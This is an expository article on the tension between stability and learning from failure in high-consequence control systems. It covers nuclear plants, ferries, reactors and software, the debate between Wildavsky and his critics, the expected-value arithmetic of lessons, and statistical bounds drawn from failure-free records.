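# Stability and learning from failure in high-consequence control systems

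## What stability and learning from failure mean

A high-consequence control system consists of a controller, the process it controls and the people who run it, in a setting where one failure can cause very large or irreversible harm. Nuclear power stations are the usual example. Airliners, chemical plants and passenger ferries also qualify, and some AI systems may in future. Designers want such systems never to fail seriously, but people learned most of what they know about safety from failures. Designers can therefore learn little from a system that never fails, and failures frequent enough to learn from may cause more harm than the lessons can justify.

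Safety researchers, nuclear engineers and control theorists have all worked on the conflict between stability and learning from failure. It is difficult partly because "stability" and "learning" each have several meanings, and an argument about one meaning is often mistaken for an argument about another.

### The control loop

A household thermostat has all the parts of a control loop. The process is the room, with its heater, its walls and the weather outside. A sensor measures the temperature, and the controller compares the measurement with the target and switches the heater on or off. The room warms or cools, and the sensor measures again. Feedback is this return of the result to the controller. If the target is 20 degrees and the room is at 18, the error is 2 degrees, and the controller acts on this error.

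Feedback can cope with a good deal that the designer did not foresee. A thermostat has no information about windows, but if someone opens one and the room cools, it turns on the heater. In an example from *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006), the same cruise controller brings cars of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 kilograms to the desired speed within about five seconds.

The price is that something has to go slightly wrong first. The alternative is feedforward, which means measuring a disturbance before it reaches the process and correcting in advance. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, has a bodily example of both. Shivering can start because the body has actually cooled, or earlier, at the sight of something that will bring cold. Feedforward avoids the error, but it needs a good model of the process, and with a poor model the correction comes at the wrong size or the wrong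 time. (The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky drew a similar line for whole societies, between anticipation, which prevents dangers before they do damage, and resilience, which overcomes trouble after it arrives.)

People form slower control loops around the machine. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes safety as a stack of these loops. Each level is a controller, and the level below is the process it controls. Staff steer the hazardous process, managers steer the staff through plans and company policy, regulators steer the company through rules, and a government steers the regulators through laws. Information comes back up through logs, incident reports, operations reviews and accident analyses.

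Delays get longer towards the top of the control hierarchy. A thermostat responds in minutes. Rasmussen cites American experience that a regulator typically needs six to ten years to develop an adequate set of detailed rules, and by then the technology may have moved on. In human control loops, unlike a thermostat's, the party being controlled can also put pressure on its controller. Rasmussen found that shipowners influenced the classification societies that were supposed to check their ships. This difference limits the comparison with engineering.

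### Three kinds of stability

In control theory, a system is stable if its behaviour stays bounded and settles after a disturbance. Åström and Murray summarise this as "bounded disturbances give bounded errors". A second meaning, common among engineers and regulators, is that a design, procedure or set of parameters can be changed only through a formal review. In a third, organisational sense, stability means that the crew does the job in much the same way from month to month and everyone knows who calls whom.

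It is tempting to think that these come as a package. They don't.

If a heating and cooling system always corrects by 2.5 degrees for every degree of error, a 1-degree error leaves the room 1.5 degrees off in the other direction. The next correction leaves it 2.25 degrees off, and the one after that about 3.4. The temperature swings more widely each time, even though the rule never changes. Similarly, when a microphone's amplifier is turned up too high, the sound builds into a howl without anyone changing the settings.

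By contrast, some systems stay within bounds only because something is always adjusting them. The Wright brothers' early aircraft was inherently unstable, so the pilot had to correct it continuously, and it would crash if he let go of the stick. Åström and Murray note that other early aviators tried to build stable aircraft, which would have been easier to fly but manoeuvred too poorly to get into the air.

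The pilot's corrections are still ordinary control, because he moves the rudder without redesigning the aircraft or necessarily changing how he flies it. Adaptation goes further by changing the controller, procedure or model itself in response to its own errors. The early motive for this also came from aircraft. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) recounts that high-performance aircraft met such a wide range of conditions that an autopilot with constant settings might work only in a small part of it. Engineers therefore looked for autopilots that would adjust their own parameters in flight so that the aircraft's behaviour could stay steady.

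Routines can change even when the design is fixed, as when practice drifts away from a written procedure that has stayed the same for years. Rasmussen says that people practically never follow rules and instructions to the letter, and he points out that civil servants can strike by working to rule. Even in nuclear control rooms, where the technology constrains the task tightly, researchers have repeatedly found operators modifying their instructions, often for sensible reasons of workload and timing. The reverse also happens. In Rasmussen's account of shipping, shipyards relied on established practice while the technology of the ships was changing fast.

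A calm organisation can also have an unsafe process. Rasmussen's main example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. A shipyard had installed equipment that made the ship heavier. Trucks were overloaded, there were too many passengers, and the crew's docking procedure changed after the company moved the ship to a different port. People in separate departments made these decisions at different times, trying to save money or time in their normal work, and none of them could see the whole situation.

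Stability in the control sense does not guarantee safety. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) report that researchers who build autonomous machines to work among people often define safety as stability, meaning that the system is guaranteed to converge to a desired value. Proving this is useful, but it does not show that the desired value is the right one. A thermostat set to 45 degrees, for example, will reliably hold a room at that temperature even if it is the wrong temperature for the room.

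### Who learns

An ordinary thermostat corrects errors without learning, because it responds to a cold room the same way every time. Learning here means changing the rule for responding, and in a high-consequence control system three parties can change that rule.

The controller itself may learn. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to a 1957 definition, under which an adaptive controller monitors its own performance and adjusts its parameters toward better performance. Engineers typically build this as an outer loop that tunes an ordinary feedback loop, which steers the process. The outer loop can make adjustments within seconds, but it can use only the measurements its designers provided.

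The operating organisation may learn when its staff read logs and incident reports and then change procedures, training or equipment. Staff can consider things that no sensor measures, such as a confusing label or a tired crew, but this kind of learning usually takes days or months.

The industry and its regulator can learn by pooling experience from many sites and changing the standards for all of them. They see the most cases but are the slowest to change. Delegating some of the work to companies can speed this up. Rasmussen describes American regulation moving from detailed prescriptions towards a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, leaving each company to work out the details for its own context. Critics worried that this left too much to the companies, and governments responded by requiring documents that showed how each company was carrying out the duty. Rasmussen's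 statement that "No control system will perform better than its measuring channel" gives the critics' worry a basis in control theory.

Rank is a poor guide to how deeply people learn from failure. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) describes three levels of safety management. At the highest, an organisation decides that its existing planning is failing in fundamental ways and revises the safety system itself. The Encyclopaedia stresses that these levels are kinds of feedback and do not correspond to the shop floor, the supervisors and the directors. For example, a maintenance crew might completely rethink a bad procedure, while a board of directors might spend a year correcting deviations from a plan that nobody has questioned.

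### Error, near miss, failure, catastrophe

In one accident that Rasmussen maps, a truck spilled oil into a drinking-water supply. His map includes snow, a narrow road, too much speed and a ruptured tank. Milder versions of the same journey help show the differences between four words that people often use interchangeably.

- The driver takes the narrow road too fast. That is an **error**, a mistake or deviation, whether or not any harm follows. On most days none does.
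- The truck slides and stops just short of the ditch. That is a **near miss**, an event that could have ended in serious harm and did not.
- The truck goes into the ditch and the tank holds. That is a **failure**, because the system has stopped doing its job, but a tow truck and a repair bill will put it right.
- The tank ruptures and the oil ruins the reservoir for good. That is a **catastrophe**, a failure that nobody can undo or compensate for by performing well afterwards.

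Official vocabularies sometimes draw these distinctions differently. ICRPaedia's *Incident* (2019), a glossary entry on radiation protection adapted from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), classes any unintended event as an incident if its actual or potential consequences are not negligible, so a near miss can be an incident. According to NEI Magazine, the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency developed an international scale in 1990, after Chernobyl, to rate nuclear events and communicate their safety significance.

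The most important distinction for the argument about learning is between recoverable and irreversible harm. Ordinary feedback assumes that harm is recoverable. O'Reilly's *Review and Outlook*, a chapter on feedback control, states this assumption openly: a controller need not get things right in one step, because "there is always another chance" to fix what remains wrong. If the harm is irreversible, later correction cannot undo it.

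An error in the same control loop may be recoverable in one use and not in another. Ashby describes a gas-heated incubator in which a capsule swells as the temperature rises and so reduces the flame. If the incubator holds eggs and overheats for an hour, the loop brings the temperature back and the controller no longer registers an error, but the embryos may be dead. Whether an error is recoverable depends on what the process affects, which the controller's signal may not measure.

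Whether recovery is possible also depends on who has to recover. An air crash is irreversible for everyone aboard, but the aviation industry survives it and redesigns. Rasmussen puts aircraft accidents, train collisions and hotel fires in a class of hazards where safety has improved largely through responses to the latest major accident. He puts nuclear power in another class, where accidents do so much damage, and the acceptable interval between them is so long, that engineers cannot base designs on past accidents and have to work from predictive models instead.

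### The conflict

Stability conflicts with learning from failure. Feedback acts on errors, so a design that prevents errors also removes the information that feedback depends on. Every change that someone makes in response to an error can also introduce a new fault.

Feedback control needs errors, but they can be small. A cruise control can correct a car's speed from a shortfall of one or two kilometres an hour. Small errors are not enough when they carry no information about large ones. A ferry company could log every late sailing for ten years and learn nothing about how the ship behaves with water on the car deck.

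Preventing accidents can make it harder to learn from failures. Hazardous plants have several layers of protection, so when one layer fails, the others hold and nobody gets a signal that anything went wrong. Rasmussen argues that where the pressure to cut costs dominates, such defences are likely to decay unnoticed. Control theory has a version of this problem. In 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum argued that a controller for an uncertain system must both steer the system and probe it. As Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise him, too much emphasis on steering may not lead to satisfactory learning.

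Operators can partly get around this problem by learning from each layer of defence separately. Suppose a plant has three independent defences and each fails on one demand in a hundred. All three then fail together once in a million demands, which is too rare for anyone to expect to see, but the staff can test each defence separately and will see plenty of single failures. This estimate relies on the defences being independent. If one round of budget cuts weakens all three so that each fails on one demand in ten, they will fail together once in a thousand demands, a thousand times as often, though the plant may look the same from outside.

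Remedies can also create risk. People tend to use up a new safety margin by working closer to the limit of safe operation, and Rasmussen gives radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. He warns that if the redesign also makes the final loss of control more abrupt, the system may be less safe than before. Controllers that retune themselves have a similar weakness, since an early adaptation rule could itself make the control loop unstable. Leaving a design unchanged is also risky, because the ships, traffic and staff around it keep changing.

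It helps to ask of any case what is held fixed, what learns, from which errors, and how fast. At Zeebrugge, the ship's basic design was fixed, while the company running it kept adapting to costs and delays, which quickly became visible in every department. The ship's margin against capsizing was also shrinking, but no department saw signs of this until the ship capsized.

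## The case for trial and error, and the case against it

In an earlier article, "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", Aaron Wildavsky had argued that trying to eliminate risk makes people less safe. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania looked like a refutation. Wildavsky (1979) denied that it was in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* written on 1 April 1979, four days after the accident began. He objected to a rule that he believed opponents of nuclear power wanted to impose, under which nobody may try anything new until they have ruled out serious failure. He called this rule trial without error and thought it would stop much more than reactors.

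### Wildavsky's argument

Wildavsky's first premise is that there is no learning without error. Scientists make progress by finding where theories fail. First models of machines are rarely reliable, and people find the faults by using them. Wildavsky was certain that the steam engine would never have survived a requirement to prove it safe in advance. He argued that fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected, and that a second generation of engineers has nothing to learn from if the first never built anything.

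Taken literally, the premise is too strong, because people also learn from success and from calculation. An engineer who calculates that a beam will break does not have to watch it break. The argument requires only the weaker premise that some important errors show up only in use, which is much harder to deny.

The second premise is that possible harms vastly outnumber those that have occurred, so anyone who must prove that no harm will occur has to rule out one hypothetical danger after another. Nobody knows beforehand which dangers are real, so most of the money goes to guarding against things that would never have happened.

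This led Wildavsky to a third premise, that spending on anticipation uses up the means of response. Money that a society spends on precautions is not available for dealing with trouble. Expensive precautions also drive out small producers and leave a few large organisations that all respond to trouble in the same way. He expected this to make serious trouble less likely, but more likely to be catastrophic when it came.

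Suppose, as an invented example, that precautions cut serious failures from one every ten years to one every hundred, but raise the damage from each failure from 10 units to 500. The average damage per year then rises from 1 unit to 5, even though most decades pass without a failure. The letter has no data on whether real precautions have this effect.

There is better evidence that societies spend money on prevention badly. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how American regulators handle dangerous technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) cite estimates of what various safety measures cost per life saved. Highway safety programmes cost about $140,000. Hydrogen recombiners, which keep explosive gas from building up inside a reactor building, cost about $3 billion, some 21,000 times as much.

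The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the reactor figure depends on the probability of accidents so rare that nobody can check the estimate against experience. Second, as Morone and Woodhouse point out, new reactor safety rules do not reduce the highway budget, because different bodies make the two decisions. If regulators dropped the recombiners, the money would not go to road safety unless someone had the authority to move it. Wildavsky's third premise holds only where resources can be moved from prevention to response.

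Wildavsky developed the argument further in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that taking risks makes life safer, and that learning from error is usually better than trying to prevent harm. Wealth matters to his argument because a rich society has spare resources to deal with whatever happens. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the following year killed, by his figure, tens of thousands.

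The example shows that wealth helps, but it does not show that response limited the harm. California had required earthquake-resistant public schools since 1933, after an earthquake damaged many school buildings in Long Beach. Such building rules are a form of anticipation, but they also came from an earlier failure, so Los Angeles had used both strategies, one after the other.

Wildavsky also drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations living with extreme swings in climate absorbed shocks better than populations in steady surroundings. The parallel with safety policy is loose, because a regulator is responsible for individual people, while an animal population can recover from a bad winter in which most of its members die.

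### When Wildavsky would anticipate

In his letter, Wildavsky described the choice as a balance between anticipation and resilience, and argued that relying on resilience alone would overload people's capacity to respond. He would guard against only the most likely or most dangerous threats and deal with the rest as they came. In energy policy, he wanted several sources of power so that the others would remain if one ran into trouble, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had seemed likely to dominate the industry.

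Wildavsky's writings contain two tests for deciding when prevention is better, and they sometimes give different answers. One is a test of knowledge. *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, a chapter of his book, says that resilience is the inferior strategy only under strict conditions, which it lists as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". People must be able to predict the danger, know the remedy and how much of it is needed, and then apply it.

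The other test is whether people could recover from an error. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagine a world in which the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People there, they say, would need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from.

For a steam boiler, both tests favor prevention. Engineers know roughly what pressure will burst it and what the explosion would do to anyone nearby, so they fit a relief valve. The tests conflict when a danger is poorly understood and irreversible. The knowledge test then favors relying on recovery, which may be impossible, while the recovery test favors prevention, although nobody knows exactly what to prevent. New high-consequence control systems often pose such dangers, and Wildavsky's general preference for resilience does not settle how to handle them.

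### Failures that cost more than they teach

Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini had studied organisations such as air traffic control and aircraft carriers. In *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991), they argue that in some technologies the harm from a major failure outweighs the value of its lessons. Organisations that run these technologies still have to learn, but without that kind of failure.

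They directed part of their criticism at incrementalism, a theory of decision-making developed mainly by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. According to this theory, sensible governments take small steps, watch what happens and correct their mistakes. For example, a town council might raise parking charges slightly, then lower them again after seeing high-street trade fall.

Incrementalism, like ordinary feedback, depends on the results of a wrong step being bearable or reversible. La Porte and Consolini identified this as its hidden assumption. The assumption plainly holds for parking charges, but it fails where a small step can have a very large result, such as when a maintenance crew leaves one valve shut in a plant.

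The disagreement with Wildavsky is narrower than it appears, because his premise covers errors of every size while the opposing claim concerns major failures. A traffic controller who notices two aircraft converging and turns one away has caught an error with almost no harm done, and both sides would want the controller to learn from it. They disagree about how much such small errors can teach about disasters, and about whether an organisation can prevent major failures while it learns.

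Morone and Woodhouse doubted the second point. La Porte had earlier cited air traffic control as an example of nearly error-free operation, and they replied that it was a special case because controllers have almost complete information and can go wrong in only a few ways. With a new chemical or a new reactor design, uncertainty is greatest at the start, so a demand for freedom from error would be strictest just when people knew least about how to meet it.

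### Strict precautions first, then learning

Morone and Woodhouse began by asking why the United States had adopted many dangerous civilian technologies and so far escaped catastrophe, when there were good reasons to expect trial and error to fail. Some trials put whole populations at risk. Some damage was irreversible, or nearly so, as when chemicals entered groundwater that would take centuries to renew itself. Evidence of harm came late. The harmful effects of the insecticide DDT, for example, took about twenty-five years to establish. More than sixty thousand chemicals were in commercial use, too many to watch closely.

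Trial and error worked better than expected with pesticides. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers took up inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists netted a tree with bees inside, sprayed the tree as usual and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s farm advisers were telling growers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. The feedback was quick, the cause was easy to test and the remedy cost little.

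A worse problem with arsenic developed more slowly. Farmers kept using it because they could see that it raised yields, and by the 1920s some orchard soils held more than forty times the natural concentration. New trees struggled to grow there. The early gains in yield had given farmers almost no information about what arsenic was doing to the soil.

Morone and Woodhouse derived two conditions for ordinary trial and error from such cases. The effects of errors must be bearable, and intelligible feedback must arrive fairly soon. If either condition fails, they would rather change the situation than give up on learning. If errors would be too severe, decision-makers should first protect people against the consequences. If results will come too late, decision-makers can try several approaches at once, as the builders of the first atomic bomb did with methods of enriching uranium. If causes are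 hard to separate, a pilot programme can hold some other influences steady.

Research on recombinant DNA, in which scientists splice genetic material from one organism into another, came closest to their ideal. In the mid-1970s people feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest, which meant keeping the organisms inside the laboratory and using ones that were unlikely to establish themselves outside. Scientists then deliberately tested some of the worst cases. The results were reassuring, and as ordinary experience also accumulated, the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, eventually dropping all the prohibitions and most of the containment requirements.

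This sequence deals with part of the conflict in Wildavsky's tests. The designer of a containment system still has to predict what could get out and what would stop it, but that is much less than predicting every mistake a researcher might make.

Trial and error also depends on being able to contain the hazard and test it. Nobody can isolate the ozone layer for an experiment. Morone and Woodhouse considered whether engineers might deliberately melt down a large reactor in a remote place, and decided that the test would probably teach too little. A meltdown can follow many courses and each test would show only one, so even several tests could be inconclusive. Testing parts of the problem has been a cheaper way to learn. In the early 1950s, engineers let water boil in small experimental reactors and found that boiling did not make the reactors unstable, as people had feared it would. They went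 on to design boiling-water reactors for power stations.

The evidence for the whole strategy is modest. It comes from five case histories in one country, and Morone and Woodhouse attribute the good record partly to luck and partly to harm that may not have appeared yet. Years without a catastrophe cannot show which precautions helped prevent one. The recombinant DNA case ended well because the feared hazard did not materialise. If it had, the containment would have faced a much harder test.

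### Keeping decisions correctable

A regulator may learn the right lesson too late to act on it. David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes this problem as a dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. In his example, British investigators early in the twentieth century thought the motor car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

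Collingridge advised decision-makers to assume that they would be wrong, because he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. He therefore recommended choosing options that are easy to correct, preferring systems that are easy to control, and keeping alternatives open. His advice is close to Wildavsky's case for variety in energy. *Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency's recommendations for handling hazards, similarly favours robust, diverse and adaptable technologies to limit the harm from surprises.

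Flexible options usually cost more. Suppose a utility can build one large power station or ten small ones in succession, and the small ones cost 20 per cent more for the same output. If the third small station reveals a serious design fault, the utility can change the remaining seven, but if the design is sound, it has spent the extra 20 per cent for nothing. Collingridge accepted such costs because the decision has to be made in ignorance, but a company whose competitors build the large station may not be able to afford them.

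His dilemma is more severe in some cases than in others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, finds that societies have tended to manage risks better where they understand the causes of harm well, even if the technology is new. For example, if a factory's unfamiliar process uses a solvent that toxicologists have studied for fifty years, there is little reason to wait for workers to fall ill before controlling the solvent.

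Collingridge's advice makes it easier to stop causing damage, but it helps less with damage already done. Even if a government can close a leaking waste dump within a week, the groundwater will still be contaminated.

From the 2000s onwards, Erik Hollnagel and others developed a school of safety research called resilience engineering. They attribute much of safety to people who adjust their work to changing conditions. Hollnagel contrasted an older approach, which studies what goes wrong, with a newer one he called Safety-II, which studies how things usually go right.

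Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, replied in *Safety III* (2020) that this misrepresents safety engineering, because engineers in aerospace and defence had for decades analysed hazards without waiting for accidents. She also objected to relying on operators to keep a system safe by adapting. Operators do have to adapt, but they can do so wrongly, especially when the system gives them poor information. She wanted designers to build systems that stay safe under ordinary variation, and even when people, software or managers exceed the expected limits. Her approach still includes learning from accidents and incidents, as a supplement to prevention.

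The 1984 chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, supports her on one point, that people have to design, pay for and maintain the capacity to respond to trouble before it starts. Water got into a storage tank and started a reaction, and at least two thousand people died. By Morone and Woodhouse's account, the plant had several means of recovery, but they were not ready. Someone had switched off the tank's cooling unit, apparently to save money. The equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service, the spare tank was full, and the pumps for the water spray were too small.

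Wildavsky could reasonably reply that people can build spare capacity without predicting which failure will occur. A fire brigade does not have to know which house will burn, because it can use the same ladders at any of them. His argument works best for general reserves like these and less well for a tank of toxic gas, where the response has to match the particular chemical and begin within minutes.

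### The price of a lesson

Simple arithmetic is enough to test the claim that some failures do more harm than their lessons prevent. Suppose an accident causes a loss L, and its lesson lowers the probability of failure in each of N later operations by d. If each later failure would also cause a loss L, the lesson prevents an expected loss of d × N × L. This exceeds the loss from the accident only if d × N is greater than 1.

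| Failure probability before and after the lesson | Later operations | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.005 | 100 | 0.5L |
| 0.01 to 0.005 | 200 | 1L |
| 0.01 to 0.005 | 1,000 | 5L |
| 0.0001 to 0.00005 | 1,000 | 0.05L |
| 0.0001 to 0.00005 | 20,000 | 1L |

When an accident teaches a lesson that halves the failure rate, the benefit outweighs the harm for an airline industry with millions of flights ahead of it, but may not for a programme that plans a hundred launches. Such a lesson also prevents fewer accidents as systems become safer. At a failure probability of one in ten thousand, halving the rate prevents one accident per 20,000 operations on average, so it takes that many later operations to offset the original accident.

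A lesson cannot reduce the failure probability below zero, so d can never exceed the original probability p. The lesson's benefit can outweigh the accident's harm only if p × N is greater than 1, which means that people would have expected more than one further accident if they had learned nothing. By this calculation, if designers have already made a catastrophe unlikely over the remaining life of a technology, no lesson from a catastrophe can outweigh the harm it causes.

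If the failure ends the series, N is zero and the lesson is worth nothing to those who bore the loss. An accident might instead have only some chance of ending the series, for example because the public might demand a ban. With an even chance of a ban, the expected saving over 1,000 operations falls from 5L to 2.5L, and the benefits of any operations that never take place are also lost. Other industries may still use the lesson, in which case their operations also count toward N.

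This arithmetic can support either Wildavsky or his critics, depending on the numbers. Wildavsky mostly had in mind technologies with many trials and modest losses, for which N is large and later users can share the benefit. La Porte and Consolini had in mind organisations for which one major failure might be the last. One of the numbers needed, d, is hard to know before an accident has happened.

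The sum also treats losses and savings as if they belonged to one person. In 1975 workers at a chemical plant in Hopewell, Virginia, turned out to have brain and liver disorders from kepone, a pesticide they were making. The plant had been illegally discharging waste into the James River, which then stayed closed to commercial fishing for several years. Morone and Woodhouse report that the case helped bring about tighter safeguards in the industry. Most of the benefit went to workers at other plants, and it did not restore the sick workers' health or make up for the fishermen's lost seasons.

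Consent matters for the same reason. A test pilot knows that the flight is a trial and can refuse it. Drivers can reduce their risk somewhat by choosing a larger car, slowing down or wearing a seat belt. Morone and Woodhouse observe that someone who lives near a reactor can reduce the risk from it only by moving away. Two accidents with the same L may therefore differ greatly in what anyone was entitled to risk. Wildavsky answered that refusing a technology also puts risks on people who did not choose them, including poor people who need cheap energy. That is a fair objection to treating inaction as neutral, but it does not show that a community has agreed to serve as the trial.

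The last omission, and the easiest to correct, is that the sum credits the accident with the whole improvement d, even if people could have achieved most of it with a smaller loss. Suppose a test would have lowered the failure probability from 0.01 to 0.006, and the accident lowers it to 0.005. The accident then adds an improvement of only 0.001, so it takes 1,000 later operations to offset the loss instead of 200. If people can learn the full lesson from a near miss that causes a hundredth of an accident's loss, it takes only two.

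Sometimes nobody acts on early evidence of a danger, and people learn the lesson later through greater harm. In 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency approved the pesticide leptophos for use on lettuce and tomatoes, despite evidence suggesting that it caused nervous disorders. Workers at the Texas plant that made it then developed severe nervous disorders, and the agency withdrew its approval.

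## How much a few failures can teach

The calculations of the losses incurred in learning a lesson treated failure probabilities as known. For a dangerous system they usually aren't, so engineers and regulators have to estimate them from long periods of successful operation, very few accidents, and a larger number of incidents that ended harmlessly.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a machine has completed n trials without failing. Assume that every trial has the same unknown probability of failure, p, and that the trials are independent. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly reject a value of p if it would have made the record less than 5 per cent likely, so the largest value they cannot reject satisfies

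(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule for samples of more than 30, to avoid reading too much into a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death has shown, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the death rate is below 1 in 20. If the rate were 1 in 20, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no deaths in 60 operations.

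For a plant, one trial can be one year of operation.

| Yearly failure rate to rule out | Failure-free years needed | Time for a fleet of 400 identical plants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 7.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 75 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 7,500 years |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The fleet that needed 75 years without a failure to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 would then need almost 120 years in all.

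Accident counts also take too long to show that a system is getting worse. Suppose the true accident rate at the 400 plants is 1 in 10,000 per plant per year, and bad maintenance doubles it. The chance of seeing no accident over the next ten years falls from 67 per cent to 45 per cent. A decade without accidents is quite likely either way, so managers who cut the maintenance budget can cite one as evidence that the cuts did no harm.

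The bound is also easy to misuse in the other direction, by treating it as an estimate of the failure rate when it is only an upper limit. After 3,000 years without a failure, the true rate might be 1 in 1,000 per year or 1 in a million. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. If ten subsystems have each run for the same 3,000 years without failing, their separate bounds add up to 1 in 100, although the whole plant's clean record supports a bound of 1 in 1,000.

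People usually know something about a machine besides its record, such as the strength of the steel in it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including this knowledge openly in the calculation, on the grounds that "It is better to be candid than conservative". But when the data contain no failures, the answer depends heavily on what the analyst believed at the start.

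### Testing software for a billion hours

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how far testing could show that critical computers were as reliable as people demanded. For critical aircraft systems, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They did not think this absurd, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure.

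The calculation assumes an observer with almost no prior opinion about the program. If the program has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running for another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take 114 years.

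Strong prior beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand has to more or less believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Finding and fixing faults during testing has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a command and control system in which each failure was followed by a repair. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units of running time. After 130, it was 1,054. The estimate had grown less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 units to 74,364. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only once in some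 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini considered several other kinds of evidence and found that each helps, but not enough. A development method that has succeeded on all of its first ten projects has, for an observer who began with no opinion of it, an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding on the eleventh. Separate teams can write separate versions of a program, so that one works when another fails, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. They concluded that even if engineers built a program this reliable, nobody would know until it had been used a great deal.

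Regulators responded to this in different ways. The guidance for certifying airliner software set no numerical target for software errors and called for good practice instead. British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers who needed greater reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. The British approach seems better because people can check claims within that limit. By the rule of three, 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands.

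### Why a redesign costs evidence

Suppose plants of one type have run for a total of 3,000 years without a serious failure, which supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of such a failure per plant each year. Engineers then redesign the cooling and control systems, and reviewers decide that only 300 of those years are still relevant to the new version. The bound rises to 1 in 100. The new design may well be safer, but the bound its owner can demonstrate is ten times weaker. A hundred plants of the new design would each have to run for 27 more years without a serious failure to restore the old bound.

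The statistical case for a fixed design is that a company that improves its plants every few years may never accumulate a long record of any one version. The company also has to allow for repairs that make a plant less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini point out that most models of software testing assume that a fix works, although a bad fix can reduce a program's reliability by any amount. In some large programs, fixes eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

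Engineers can keep more of their evidence by changing one part at a time, testing that part separately, and running each version long enough to build up a record. This works if the parts interact in simple ways. Otherwise, strengthening one part of a structure may move the strain to another part that was not designed to take it.

The case for leaving things alone has limits, however, because an understanding of causes can justify a change long before there is enough operating data to do so. Suppose three plants have failed in 3,000 years of combined operation, all because of the same valve, and a replacement valve has run for 300 years without trouble. Going by the bounds alone, an owner would keep the old valve, since 300 years without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100 per year. But keeping it would be foolish if engineers understand why the old valve sticks and can see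 that the new one has no part that could stick in that way.

A record can also lose its relevance when the design hasn't changed. A product's reliability always depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a program's results in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Suppose all but 40 of the 3,000 clean years came from plants cooled by river water below 20 degrees. If hot summers become normal, only the 40 years with warmer water are relevant, and the bound is about 1 in 13. The record of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* lost relevance in much the same way when the ship changed port. A formal review would catch a redesign of this importance, but often no review is required when the environment changes.

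### Counting near misses

In 1991 the organisation theorists James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz published "Learning from Samples of One or Fewer", a conceptual essay on how organisations learn from rare events. It is illustrated with cases but has no experiment or dataset of its own. March and his colleagues suggested that organisations could examine a single event in more detail and from several points of view, and could treat near misses, and even imagined accidents, as additions to the sample.

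Near misses are statistically useful because they happen more often than accidents. Suppose accidents happen once in 10,000 plant-years, each begins with a loss of outside power, and 1 in 100 power losses turns into an accident. In 3,000 plant-years, a fleet should expect 0.3 accidents and 30 power losses. If both rates doubled, the staff would notice power losses rising to 60, but they couldn't detect the rise in expected accidents from 0.3 to 0.6.

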